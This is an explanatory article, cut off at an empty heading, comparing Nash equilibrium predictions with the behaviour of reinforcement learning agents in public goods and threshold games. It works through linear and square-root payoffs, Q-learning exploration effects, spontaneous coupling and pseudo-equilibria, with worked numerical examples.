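# Do Nash equilibria predict what reinforcement learning agents do with a shared resource?

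## What does equilibrium predict for agents who share a pool?

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Economists use the game to study charitable giving and other shared benefits, and computer scientists use it to study groups of programs that learn by trial and error. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises when agents take from a common stock, such as a fishery, because whatever one agent takes is gone for the rest.

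Game theory's standard prediction for agents who share a resource is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. In simple games, a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. But the definition doesn't explain how agents would reach an equilibrium, and there is no general guarantee about where a learning algorithm will end up. Comparing the equilibrium with what agents learn requires a game whose equilibrium is known and a clear picture of what the learners do.

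### The linear game

In the simplest version every unit in the pool is worth the same as the one before. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, use a typical set-up. Four agents each receive one token per round and choose what fraction of it to pay in. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. If a_i is what agent i pays, its payoff is

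payoff_i = 1 − a_i + (1.6 / 4) × (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4)

The return per unit, which is what a contributor gets back from one unit paid into the pool, is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. A token is worth 1 to an agent that keeps it and 0.4 to an agent that pays it in, so an agent loses 0.6 by paying. The table gives an agent's payoff from keeping or paying its whole token, for every number of others who pay.

| Others who pay | Agent keeps its token | Agent pays its token |
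|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most, given what the others do. In every row, the best response is to contribute nothing, so contributing nothing is a dominant strategy. When all four agents do this, the pool stays empty and each ends with 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If all four contributed in full, each would end with 1.6. That is the social optimum, the behaviour that gives the group the largest total payoff. It isn't an equilibrium, because any one agent could then raise its payoff from 1.6 to 2.2 by free-riding, which means taking a share of the pool's benefit without contributing.

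*A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) derives the prediction for any return per unit m and any number of agents n. When m is between 1/n and 1, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff but raises the group's total, and the equilibrium contribution is zero. The worked example is in this range, since m = 0.4 is between 0.25 and 1. The prediction is the same throughout the range, so a return of 0.3 and a return of 0.9 both give zero. When m is above 1, contributing everything is the dominant strategy, and individual and group interests no longer conflict. When m is exactly 1, a token is worth the same to an agent whether it is kept or contributed, so any contribution is consistent with equilibrium. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) states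 the same result with a payoff formula that leaves out the initial token, which lowers every payoff by a constant and changes no decision.

The linear game is an awkward test of the theory because zero is the lowest possible contribution, so every mistake looks like generosity. *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, by Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, makes this criticism of experiments with people. In one experiment it describes, with groups of four and a return per unit of 0.5, the share of choices at zero rose from 20 percent in the first round to 70 percent in the eleventh and last. The remaining contributions could come from kindness or from confusion, and the two can't be separated in this game. The same problem arises with a learning program that still contributes occasionally because it is testing its options.

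### A pool with diminishing returns

Linear pools are probably the exception in nature, according to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024). Often each further unit contributed adds less than the last, as when a shared store fills up. Diminishing returns move the equilibrium away from the edge of the range of possible contributions, so an agent's contribution can fall above or below it.

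Suppose that four agents have 20 units each, and that a pool containing X units in total is worth 4√X to every one of them. If x_i is what agent i pays, then

payoff_i = 20 − x_i + 4√X

Menietti and colleagues recount that the economist Joel Guttman used a root function of this general kind in experiments in 1986. The numbers here are chosen for convenience. One more unit costs its payer 1 and brings that payer 2/√X, the slope of 4√X. Paying more is worthwhile as long as 2/√X exceeds 1, which means X is below 4, so the equilibrium total is 4. If the agents split it evenly, each pays 1 and earns 20 − 1 + 8 = 27.

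Each unit contributed benefits all four agents, so the group's return on it is 8/√X, which stays above the 1 unit given up until X reaches 64. At the social optimum, split evenly, each agent contributes 16 and ends with 20 − 16 + 32 = 36, compared with 20 if the pool were empty. At equilibrium, each agent gains 7 of the 16 units it could gain from the pool, so unlike in the linear game, equilibrium does not predict complete failure.

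*Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) gives the general condition behind this. A self-interested agent contributes until its private marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, ignoring the benefits to others. The shortfall grows with the size of the group. In the square-root game, the equilibrium total is 4 for any number of agents, because an individual's calculation doesn't depend on that number. The optimal total for n agents is 4n², which is 64 for four agents and 100 for five, and 100 is all that five agents own.

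Any split of the 4 among the four agents is an equilibrium. An agent's best response is to pay the difference between 4 and what the others pay, or nothing if the others already pay 4 or more. Anderson and colleagues, who study a similar game with a quadratic payoff, describe this as a decision to "top up" the total. When the four payments add up to 4, each agent is already paying exactly that difference, so none can gain by changing its payment. This is true when each agent pays 1, and also when one agent pays all 4 and the rest pay nothing. In the second case, the lone payer earns 24 and the others earn 28, but the payer would earn only 20 if it stopped paying.

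Contributions must total 4 in equilibrium, because any agent gains by adding a little when the total is below 4, and any contributing agent gains by cutting back when it is above 4. Even if agents can contribute only whole units, there are 35 ways to divide the 4 among them. Equilibrium therefore determines the total and the group's combined payoff of 108, but not how much each agent contributes.

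The game also has a practical difficulty, which is that payoffs are almost flat near the equilibrium. An agent whose partners pay 3 between them earns 27 by paying 1, about 26.94 by paying 2 and about 26.93 by paying nothing. Missing the best choice by one unit therefore lowers the agent's payoff by less than 0.3 percent. In the linear game, paying into an otherwise empty pool lowers it by 60 percent. Menietti and colleagues regard this weak incentive as a drawback of smooth payoff curves in general. In most of the experiments with such curves that they review, people chose the equilibrium payment between 0 and 33 percent of the time, and average payments often stayed near half of what people had, wherever the equilibrium lay. Those experiments tested people rather than learning algorithms, but a program that estimates payoffs from experience has to detect the same small differences.

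### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward over time. It does not need to know the payoff formula. An independent learner uses only its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. The main attraction of this method is that it scales. A learner that tracked every combination of the agents' actions would soon have too many to try. For ten agents with five actions each, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 9,765,625 combinations, whereas an independent learner compares only its own five actions.

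Q-learning is the standard example. The agent keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the agent's estimate of the action's value from its latest experience and its old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation. If the situation never changes, the future term is the same whatever the agent does now, so only the immediate reward distinguishes the actions.

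Suppose an agent in the linear game has α = 0.1, ignores the future, and currently values paying at 1.0. If it pays in a round when two others also pay, its reward is 1.2 and its estimate rises to 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02. If it then pays alone in the next round, its reward is 0.4 and the estimate drops to about 0.96.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that another is better. One remedy is to act at random in a fixed share of moves, called the exploration rate, ε (epsilon), and take the action with the highest Q-value in the rest. Another is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. If keeping the token has a Q-value of 1.0 and paying it has a Q-value of 0.4, an agent pays about 27 percent of the time at temperature 0.6 and about once in 400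 rounds at temperature 0.1.

Random moves at rate ε occur regardless of how much reward they lose, whereas a temperature makes a mistake rarer the more reward it loses. At temperature 0.1, the agent almost never pays in the linear game, but near the equilibrium of the square-root game, its probability of paying 2 units would be more than half its probability of paying the correct 1. Anderson and colleagues apply the same exponential formula to human error. They call the state in which all the agents' choice probabilities are consistent with one another a logit equilibrium, which is a different prediction from the Nash equilibrium.

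Q-learning is value-based, meaning that the agent estimates the value of each action and chooses actions based on those estimates. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains that policy-based methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Actor-critic methods learn both values and a policy. The critic estimates values, and training uses those estimates to evaluate the actions the actor chooses.

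Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which much recent work uses, belongs to this last family. Its distinctive feature is that it limits the incentive to change the policy in a single update. PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and gives no further credit for change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, for instance, and an action that did well had probability 0.5, PPO gives no extra credit for raising that probability past 0.6 in that update.

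Running PPO separately for each agent is also independent learning. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025), a study of public goods games among neighbours, objects that ordinary PPO ignores how far each agent's payoff depends on the others. One alternative gives the critic every agent's actions during training, after which each agent acts on its own observations. Agents trained this way are not independent learners, so their results do not automatically apply to agents that are.

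### Why the ground moves

The earlier agent's estimate for paying went up and then down because the other agents had changed their behaviour, even though its own behaviour and the rules of the game had stayed the same. This problem is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states precisely that even if the game and an agent's own policy stay fixed, the agent's expected return can change because other agents are updating their policies.

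A more serious problem than noise is that an agent's estimates depend on what the others were doing when it tried each action. If an agent tried paying while two others were paying, and tried keeping its token while nobody was, it received 1.2 for paying and 1.0 for keeping. It therefore ranks paying first, although keeping is better by 0.6 in every row of the table. The agent will correct this error if the others keep their behavior fixed for long enough. But they are learning too, and the agent changes the rewards they receive when it pays.

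In an environment with fixed rules, a single Q-learner's estimates provably converge to the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the usual criterion for that pace, which is that the learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can overcome a bad start, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that it eventually settles. The proof no longer applies once the other agents learn as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the possible consequences.

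Learning can still succeed without a guarantee, however. In the linear game, an agent's best action is the same whatever the others do, so the shifting environment changes the size of the rewards but not which action is actually best. In the square-root game, the best payment depends on what the others pay, so it can change as they learn.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that whether researchers should avoid independent learners depends on their purpose. Someone designing good agents may well want a better method, but a researcher studying what happens when self-interested learners meet can treat the shifting environment as part of what the model should capture. For the second purpose, the assumption that agents do not reason about one another's learning is a form of limited rationality, and where they end up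 is an empirical question.

### Games in which the situation changes

Both worked games reset after every round, but many shared resources carry over, so a stock that agents deplete today is smaller tomorrow. The standard model for this is the Markov game, which is played over many steps in a situation, or state, that changes with the agents' actions. A researcher specifies one by listing the possible states, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and the reward each agent receives. Often each agent sees only part of the state. A repeated game with fixed payoffs is the special case with a single state.

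A Markov game may have no single action that counts as cooperating. In Gathering, an example from Leibo and colleagues, two agents move around a grid and collect apples that grow back after a delay. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A single shot tells an observer little, so the labels "cooperate" and "defect" apply to policies, or whole courses of behaviour, such as firing whenever a rival comes near the apples. A Markov game of this kind, in which individual and group interests also conflict, is called a sequential social dilemma.

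To test formally whether a game is a dilemma, the researcher picks a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, plays them against each other, and records four long-run payoffs. Each agent earns R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The game is a dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and agents have a reason to defect, either greed (T above R) or fear (P above S).

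The linear game with two agents and a multiplier of 1.6 meets the conditions for a dilemma. Its return per unit is 0.8, which gives R = 1.6, P = 1, T = 1.8 and S = 0.8, so both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) are present. For larger groups, researchers use a Schelling diagram, which plots what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other agents who cooperate. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses this test and reports that the simulated commons Clean Up is also a dilemma.

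This procedure shows that a conflict of interest exists, but it does not find the equilibrium of the whole game. The four payoffs depend on which policies the researcher sampled and on the threshold, such as a rate of beam use, that the researcher used to separate cooperation from defection. An agent could have a profitable policy outside both sampled sets, so "both defect" may be an equilibrium of the payoff table but not of the underlying Markov game.

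### What a fair test needs

An equilibrium prediction depends on the rewards the agents train on and on what they can observe. If learners contribute more than predicted, the researcher may have analysed the wrong game, so the result doesn't yet show that the theory is wrong. Kulkarni and Brunswicker, for example, use the linear payoffs worked out above, but they reward their PPO agent for the contributions of the other three agents, who adjust towards a satisfactory payoff instead of maximising. Even if the payoff formula implies zero contributions from self-interested agents, it doesn't predict them for this group.

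Memory matters in the same way, because agents that observe earlier rounds can make their payments depend on what others did, and repeated games can have cooperative equilibria that the single round lacks. The one-round equilibrium is also the wrong benchmark if the pool has a stock that grows or shrinks, because an agent that takes less today may benefit later.

The comparison also has to allow for several equilibria. In the square-root game, one agent contributing 4 and the other three contributing nothing is an equilibrium, but a researcher who checked each agent against the even split would count four failures. The equilibria of this game all have the same total, so the researcher should check the total instead. If a game's equilibria have different totals, the researcher needs the full list of equilibria.

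Finally, the learning must have stopped, and average rewards can hide that it hasn't. For example, four agents in the square-root game could all start at zero and switch to their best responses at the same moment. Each sees an empty pool and contributes 4, for a total of 16. Each then sees the others contributing 12 and contributes nothing, and the cycle repeats. They earn 26 on average, close to the equilibrium payoff of 27, but they are never at an equilibrium. Real learners take smaller steps, but a flat line of average rewards doesn't prove that they have stopped learning either.

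A flat line can also come from the training schedule, since agents whose learning rate has shrunk to almost nothing barely change their behavior, whether or not they have reached an equilibrium. Leftover exploration also distorts the count. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, so one move in ten was still random at the end. If four agents in the square-root game had all learned to pay 1, but still chose a random whole number from 0 to 20 in a tenth of rounds, they would pay an average total of 7.6 per round, nearly twice the equilibrium total.

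## Do learners stop contributing when contributing never pays?

The easiest case for equilibrium theory is a game in which contributing nothing is best whatever the others do and the agents have no memory of earlier rounds. Agents without memory can't reward or punish others for past actions, which rules out the cooperative equilibria of repeated games and leaves zero as the only equilibrium contribution. Many published experiments don't meet both conditions. Zheng and colleagues review several public goods games among Q-learners, but most of those agents observe at least their own last action, which is a form of memory. In the experiments that meet both conditions, Q-learners still often keep contributing.

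### A population that stops at 70 percent

Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, studied large populations in which each agent either cooperates by contributing or defects by not contributing. If a share ψ of the population cooperates, a defector receives 1.5ψ and a cooperator receives 1.5ψ − 0.5. A defector always receives 0.5 more, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. They simulated each setting 100 times with 1,000 agents, whose probability of defecting initially averaged about 0.5.

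The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and chose actions by the exponential rule at a temperature of 0.5 (given as 2 in the paper, which defines temperature as the reciprocal). Their average probability of defecting rose and then levelled off at about 0.7. Hu and colleagues conclude that Q-learners may never fully converge to the equilibrium, even though it is the only one.

The temperature is enough to explain this number. The gap in value between the two actions is 0.5, the same as the temperature, so even agents whose estimates were exactly right would defect only 73 percent of the time, which is the logit equilibrium of this game. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents misjudged the game.

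The other two learning methods in the study have no temperature. An agent using Cross learning keeps no estimates of value. It stores a probability for each action, and after each round it shifts probability towards the action it has just taken, in proportion to the reward. If p is its probability of defecting and α is the step size, the expected change per round is

α × p × (1 − p) × (reward for defecting − reward for cooperating) = 0.5 × α × p × (1 − p)

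This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the agent drifts towards full defection. At the study's step size of 0.01, getting from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 920 rounds. One weakness of the method is that an agent whose p reaches exactly 0 never defects again. In the last method, infinitesimal gradient ascent, each agent observes the reward for both actions in every round and moves its probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward, which in this game is always towards defecting. Hu and colleagues report that all three populations moved towards defection, but to very different degrees.

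### The exploration floor

Agents that explore at a fixed rate have a similar problem. With two actions, half of an agent's random moves are contributions, so its contribution rate can't fall below half its exploration rate. At an exploration rate of 0.1, it contributes in 5 percent of rounds even if it has learned the game perfectly.

At the 5 percent floor, at least one agent in a group of four contributes in about 19 percent of rounds. In the four-agent linear game from the previous section, the agents would average a payoff of 1.03 per round, compared with 1 at equilibrium. An observer who saw only contributions and payoffs might take this for weak but persistent cooperation.

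A researcher can check for the floor by switching off exploration after training and counting contributions again, or by reading the Q-values directly. If keeping has a higher Q-value than contributing, the agents have learned what the theory predicts, and the remaining contributions are noise from exploration. If contributing has the higher Q-value, the explanation must lie in how the agents learned those estimates.

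### How two learners switch together

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, find wrong estimates of this kind in a two-player public goods game. Each player has 2 dollars and decides whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between both players. At g = 1.8, each player ends up with 3.6 dollars if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with 1.8 and the other with 3.8. Keeping the money therefore earns a player 0.2 dollars more than investing it, whatever the other player does.

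The authors ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each of 11 values of g, using Q-learners with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agents learned to defect only when g was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, with short spells of defection at irregular intervals. Random exploration can't explain this cooperation, because much of the time the agents estimated a higher value for cooperating than for defecting.

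The paper calls the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently and can't observe each other, but their estimates become linked because each agent's reward depends on both agents' actions.

1. Both agents value cooperating more, so they earn 3.6 in most rounds.
2. Occasionally one of them defects at random and earns 3.8. Its estimate for defecting creeps up and eventually passes its estimate for cooperating.
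3. Suppose this happens to Alice first. She now defects in nearly every round, and Bob's reward for cooperating falls from 3.6 to 1.8. His estimate for cooperating soon drops below his estimate for defecting, so he starts to defect too.
4. Both now earn about 2. They defect in 95 percent of rounds, so their estimates for defecting fall fast. They cooperate in only 5 percent of rounds, so their estimates for cooperating hardly move.
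5. The estimate for defecting drops below the outdated estimate for cooperating. Both agents go back to cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

Alice rarely finds out how bad it is to cooperate while Bob defects, because she and Bob start cooperating again at nearly the same time. Her estimate of the value of cooperating comes almost entirely from rounds when Bob also cooperated, while her estimate of the value of defecting includes many rounds when he defected.

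A higher g strengthens the effect in two ways. It reduces the gain from defecting alone, so a spell of defection takes longer to begin, and it makes mutual defection worse relative to mutual cooperation, so the spell ends sooner.

### A resting state that is not an equilibrium

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out when this kind of cooperation can last. In their two-player game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other agent's by b, where b is larger than c. Alice and Bob's game is the same, apart from a constant, with c = 2 − g and b = g.

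The analysis follows two Q-learners that start with identical estimates and take very small learning steps. Chance variations then average out, and the cycles shrink to a single resting point at which both actions have the same estimated value. The agents still alternate between them, but they favour cooperating more than half of the time. This point exists when the exploration rate ε satisfies

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

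For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 0.42. Banchio and Mantegazza derive the same condition for their game, where the limit is 0.67 at g = 1.8.

With b = 3, c = 1 and an exploration rate of 0.1, defecting earns an average of 1 more per round than cooperating, whether both agents favour cooperating or both favour defecting. These figures count only immediate rewards, since future rewards add the same amount to both estimates. While both agents favour cooperating, each cooperates in 95 percent of rounds, so cooperating earns an average of 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 and defecting earns 2.85. While both favour defecting, cooperating earns −0.85 and defecting earns 0.15.

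At the resting point, the agents favour cooperating about 97 percent of the time. Almost all of an agent's experience of cooperating therefore comes from the good spells, and its estimate for cooperating is 1.85. But an agent defects rarely during the good spells and almost always during the bad ones, so only 63 percent of its experience of defecting comes from the good spells. Its estimate for defecting is 0.63 × 2.85 + 0.37 × 0.15, which is also 1.85. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an advantage present in every subgroup disappears when the subgroups are pooled.

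The resting point is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could earn more by always defecting. Over all rounds, each agent cooperates about 92 percent of the time and earns about 1.85. If one agent defected in every round while the other kept cooperating 92 percent of the time, the defector would earn 0.92 × 3, or about 2.77. The agents stay where they are because they undervalue defecting by about 0.92 per round, so Geng and colleagues call the point a pseudo-equilibrium.

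Mutual defection is also a stable resting point at every exploration rate. The table shows the overall share of cooperative moves at each resting point, calculated from the paper's formulas with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Exploration rate | At the cooperative resting point | At mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
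| 0.5 | does not exist | 25% |

Where both points exist, the agents' starting estimates determine which one they reach. When exploration is rare, agents that initially value cooperating more end up at the cooperative point. Agents that initially value defecting more also end up there if their estimate for cooperating is higher than the mutual-defection payoff, because their estimate for defecting falls towards that payoff and drops below their estimate for cooperating. Starting estimates this high are not unusual, since programmers often set them high so that an agent tries every action before it settles.

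The assumption that both agents start alike and stay alike is strong, since their estimates diverge as soon as one makes a random move. But the simulations suggest that it causes little error with two agents. Banchio and Mantegazza ran 50 simulations from each point on a grid of starting values at g = 1.8. Every run produced cooperation where the theory predicts it, and so did some runs where the theory predicts defection. The predicted share of time spent cooperating also matched the simulations closely.

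The result is less certain for larger groups. In the four-agent linear game, an agent lowers its own payoff by 0.6 when it contributes, and gains 1.2 when the other three all contribute. If all four agents stayed synchronized, the same algebra would put the limit on the exploration rate at 1 − √(0.6/1.2), or 0.29. But four independent learners may not stay that synchronized, and simulations with two agents can't show whether they do.

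### Is it only poor exploration?

Geng and colleagues think this cooperation is an artefact, and that agents who explored properly would defect. They attribute the pseudo-equilibrium to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, and look elsewhere for conditions under which cooperating is actually in an agent's interest. Economists have had the same argument about pricing programs. Banchio and Mantegazza quote a definition by Calvano and colleagues under which high prices don't count as collusion if they result from a failure to optimise. Banchio and Mantegazza reply that a mistake learning programs make systematically still keeps prices high.

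More exploration removes the cooperative resting point, but a constant rate high enough to do so also keeps agents from defecting consistently. With b = 3 and c = 1, the rate has to exceed 0.42, so agents that have learned to defect still cooperate by chance in at least 21 percent of rounds. At g = 1.8, they would cooperate in a third of rounds. Banchio and Mantegazza note that studies of Q-learning in games usually set the rate at 0.1 or lower, well inside the range where coupling can occur.

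A schedule could avoid this problem by having agents explore above the limit until they settle on defection, and then explore less. Because mutual defection is stable at every exploration rate, they should keep defecting. Starting at a high rate would not be enough, though, unless the agents kept exploring above the limit long enough for their estimates to settle.

A sharper test leaves exploration low and changes only how agents update their estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a broad class of learners, including Q-learners, finds a dominant strategy if the estimates for all actions adjust at the same average speed. An agent can achieve this by working out, after each round, what the other action would have earned and updating both estimates. In the game with b and c, the gap between the two estimates then approaches c whatever the other agent does, and coupling can't begin. Alternatively,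 the agent can divide each update by the probability of the action taken. Each trial of an action taken in 5 percent of rounds then moves that action's estimate 19 times as far as a trial of one taken in 95 percent.

The problem is that estimates for rarely used actions go out of date. Rare exploration is one cause, but "poor exploration" is not quite the right diagnosis, because neither remedy adds any exploration. The first remedy also requires the agent to work out what the other action would have earned. In the linear game, that calculation already shows that contributing lowers the agent's payoff by 0.6, which the agent was supposed to learn from experience.

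Actor-critic learning supports this diagnosis, at least in theory. In the version that Geng and colleagues analyse, the critic learns much faster than the policy changes, so its values are always up to date. In this game, their equation for the policy has the same form as the one for Cross learning, and the probability of cooperating shrinks steadily. That result would not be guaranteed if the critic lagged behind the policy, because its values could be out of date.

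### When exploration becomes very rare

In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) studies the opposite case, in which exploration by two Q-learners without memory approaches zero. In this limit, agents that explore at a fixed rate always spend nearly all their time in mutual defection.

The reason is that random moves can lead a pair out of cooperation more easily than out of defection. When both agents cooperate, a single random defection raises one agent's estimate for defecting, and the increase remains until that agent next defects. A series of these single moves can tip the pair into defection. In the most stable state of mutual defection, each agent's estimate for cooperating has sunk to what a lone cooperator earns, so a single random act of cooperation earns exactly that amount and leaves the estimate unchanged. Only random cooperation by both agents in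 the same round can raise the estimates, and as the exploration rate falls, this becomes rare much faster than single random moves do.

This seems to contradict the table above, where less exploration means more cooperation, but the two analyses take different limits. Geng and colleagues fix the exploration rate and shrink the learning steps until no single random move matters. Dolgopolov fixes the learning rate and makes random moves so rare that the agents settle completely between them. Dolgopolov's limit describes a very long run, since at an exploration rate of 0.01, two agents that both favour defecting cooperate by chance in the same round about once in 40,000 rounds. The simulations by Banchio and Mantegazza use small learning steps and frequent exploration, so they are closer to the limit Geng and colleagues take.

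Whether softmax agents stop contributing in the long run depends on the learning rate. As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of choosing an action valued d below the best one is roughly exp(−d/T). The probability of a series of such choices depends on the sum of their gaps d, so the pair ends up in the state that takes the larger sum to leave.

In the linear game with two agents and a multiplier of 1.6, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1.6, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0.8. The agents leave the most stable cooperative state only if one of them tries defecting when it values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 1.6, a gap of 0.6. They leave defection only if both cooperate when each values cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1, a gap of 0.2 each and 0.4 in total. The outcome then depends on how much that one round changes their estimates.

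- At a learning rate of 0.2, each estimate for cooperating rises from 0.8 to 0.96. A second joint attempt adds 0.08 and lifts the estimates above 1. The total is 0.48, which is less than 0.6, so the agents end up cooperating.
- At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates need three joint attempts to pass 1. The total is about 0.74, which is more than 0.6, so the agents end up defecting.

In this game, the switch between defection and cooperation comes at a learning rate of about 0.13. In general, Dolgopolov shows that a low enough learning rate always leads to defection, and that one slow learner is enough to prevent cooperation. Some learners end up cooperating even when random moves have almost disappeared, which weakens the reply that cooperation is an artefact of those moves. However, low learning rates are common in practice, which limits how widely the cooperation result applies.

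### Larger groups and selection

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, report a more striking departure from equilibrium in a group of five. A contributor gives up 1 and every member, including the contributor, receives 0.9, so contributing always loses 0.1. The agents chose actions using a temperature of 0.5. With a high learning rate and little weight on future rewards, they contributed 85 percent of the time after 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. They contributed about as often when each contribution returned 1.1 to every member, so that contributing always gained 0.1.

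Temperature explains only part of this. If agents estimated payoffs correctly, a loss of 0.1 from contributing would give a contribution rate of 45 percent at temperature 0.5. To contribute 85 percent of the time, an agent would have to value contributing about 0.87 more than keeping, when the true difference is −0.1. Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff in this game depends mostly on what the others do. Its own choice changes its payoff by 0.1, while the other four can change it by 3.6, so even a weak link between its choices and theirs could outweigh the true difference. Coupling would produce this effect, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Five hundred rounds is also short, and the agents might have contributed less later.

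The paper also examines how exploration changes when agents compete. In the full model, agents die at random and the offspring of others replace them. More successful agents are more likely to reproduce. To see how temperature would evolve, the authors use a simplified set of equations and repeatedly check whether an agent with a slightly higher temperature could spread through the group. Depending on the game, selection raised the temperature, lowered it, or moved it towards an intermediate value.

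They mapped this out for groups of three in which adding contributors never reduces the reward. When full contribution gave each agent a reward above 3, selection raised the temperature, provided two contributors already produced a large enough reward. When that reward was below 3, selection mostly lowered the temperature. With three agents and a cost of 1, each extra contribution can raise the contributor's reward by more than its cost only if full contribution brings each agent more than 3.

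A linear game with three agents and a return of 0.9 falls below the line, because full contribution brings each agent 2.7. Competition would therefore probably favour less exploration in this kind of game, where contributing never raises an agent's own payoff. Agents that explore less make fewer contributions by chance, but they are also slower to correct an outdated belief that contributing is worthwhile.

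## Which equilibrium do learners reach when there are several?

In a threshold game, the group benefits only if total contributions reach a target. A sea wall, for example, protects nobody if it is only half built. When the total is close to the target, one contribution can decide the outcome, so contributing can be in an agent's own interest, which it never is in the linear game. When the total is far below the target, a single contribution is wasted. Such a game can have one equilibrium in which nobody contributes and others in which the group contributes just enough to reach the target, so we can't infer how much agents contribute just from knowing that they are at equilibrium.

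The collective-risk dilemma is a threshold game in which the benefit is avoiding a disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, work out every equilibrium without random choices for a version with six players. Each player has 40 units and can pay some of them into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p. When p is below 1, there are two kinds of equilibrium:

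- Nobody pays. A single player has only 40 units and can't reach 120 alone, so paying would only lower its own payoff.
- The payments add up to exactly 120, and no player pays more than 40p. A player who pays x keeps 40 − x. If it stopped paying, the group would miss the target and the player would keep 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is no better as long as x is at most 40p.

Below p = 0.5, six players paying at most 40p each can't reach 120, so only the first kind exists. At p = 0.5, players reach the target in equilibrium only if everyone pays 20. At p = 0.9, the limit is 36 units, which allows very unequal splits. For example, three players could pay 36 each, a fourth 12, and the other two nothing. The players would keep 20 units on average, compared with an expected 4 units if nobody paid.

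### The learning rule matters

Small coordination games show how much the outcome can depend on the learners. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between a safe action with a modest payoff and a risky action that gives a higher payoff only if both choose it. The game has one equilibrium where both choose the safe action and another where both choose the risky one. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two learning rules in a two-stage version. Learners that gradually stop choosing at random end up at the safe equilibrium, while a rule designed to find the best joint outcome leads to the better one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varies the agents' aversion to risk. The most risk-averse agents settled on the safe equilibrium, with a combined return near 20, and the least risk-averse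 reached a return near 60.

The equilibrium that learners reach also depends on where they start. Hu and colleagues simulated a population choosing between two kinds of computer, each more useful as more people own it. The initial choices affected the outcome less when agents used Q-learning than when they used Cross learning or gradient ascent.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a vast number of equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that reporting that agents reached one of them therefore conveys almost nothing, and that a result about which one they reached is a result about the algorithm. The same caution applies to threshold games, although their equilibria are fewer and easier to list.

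### Rich and poor agents facing the same risk

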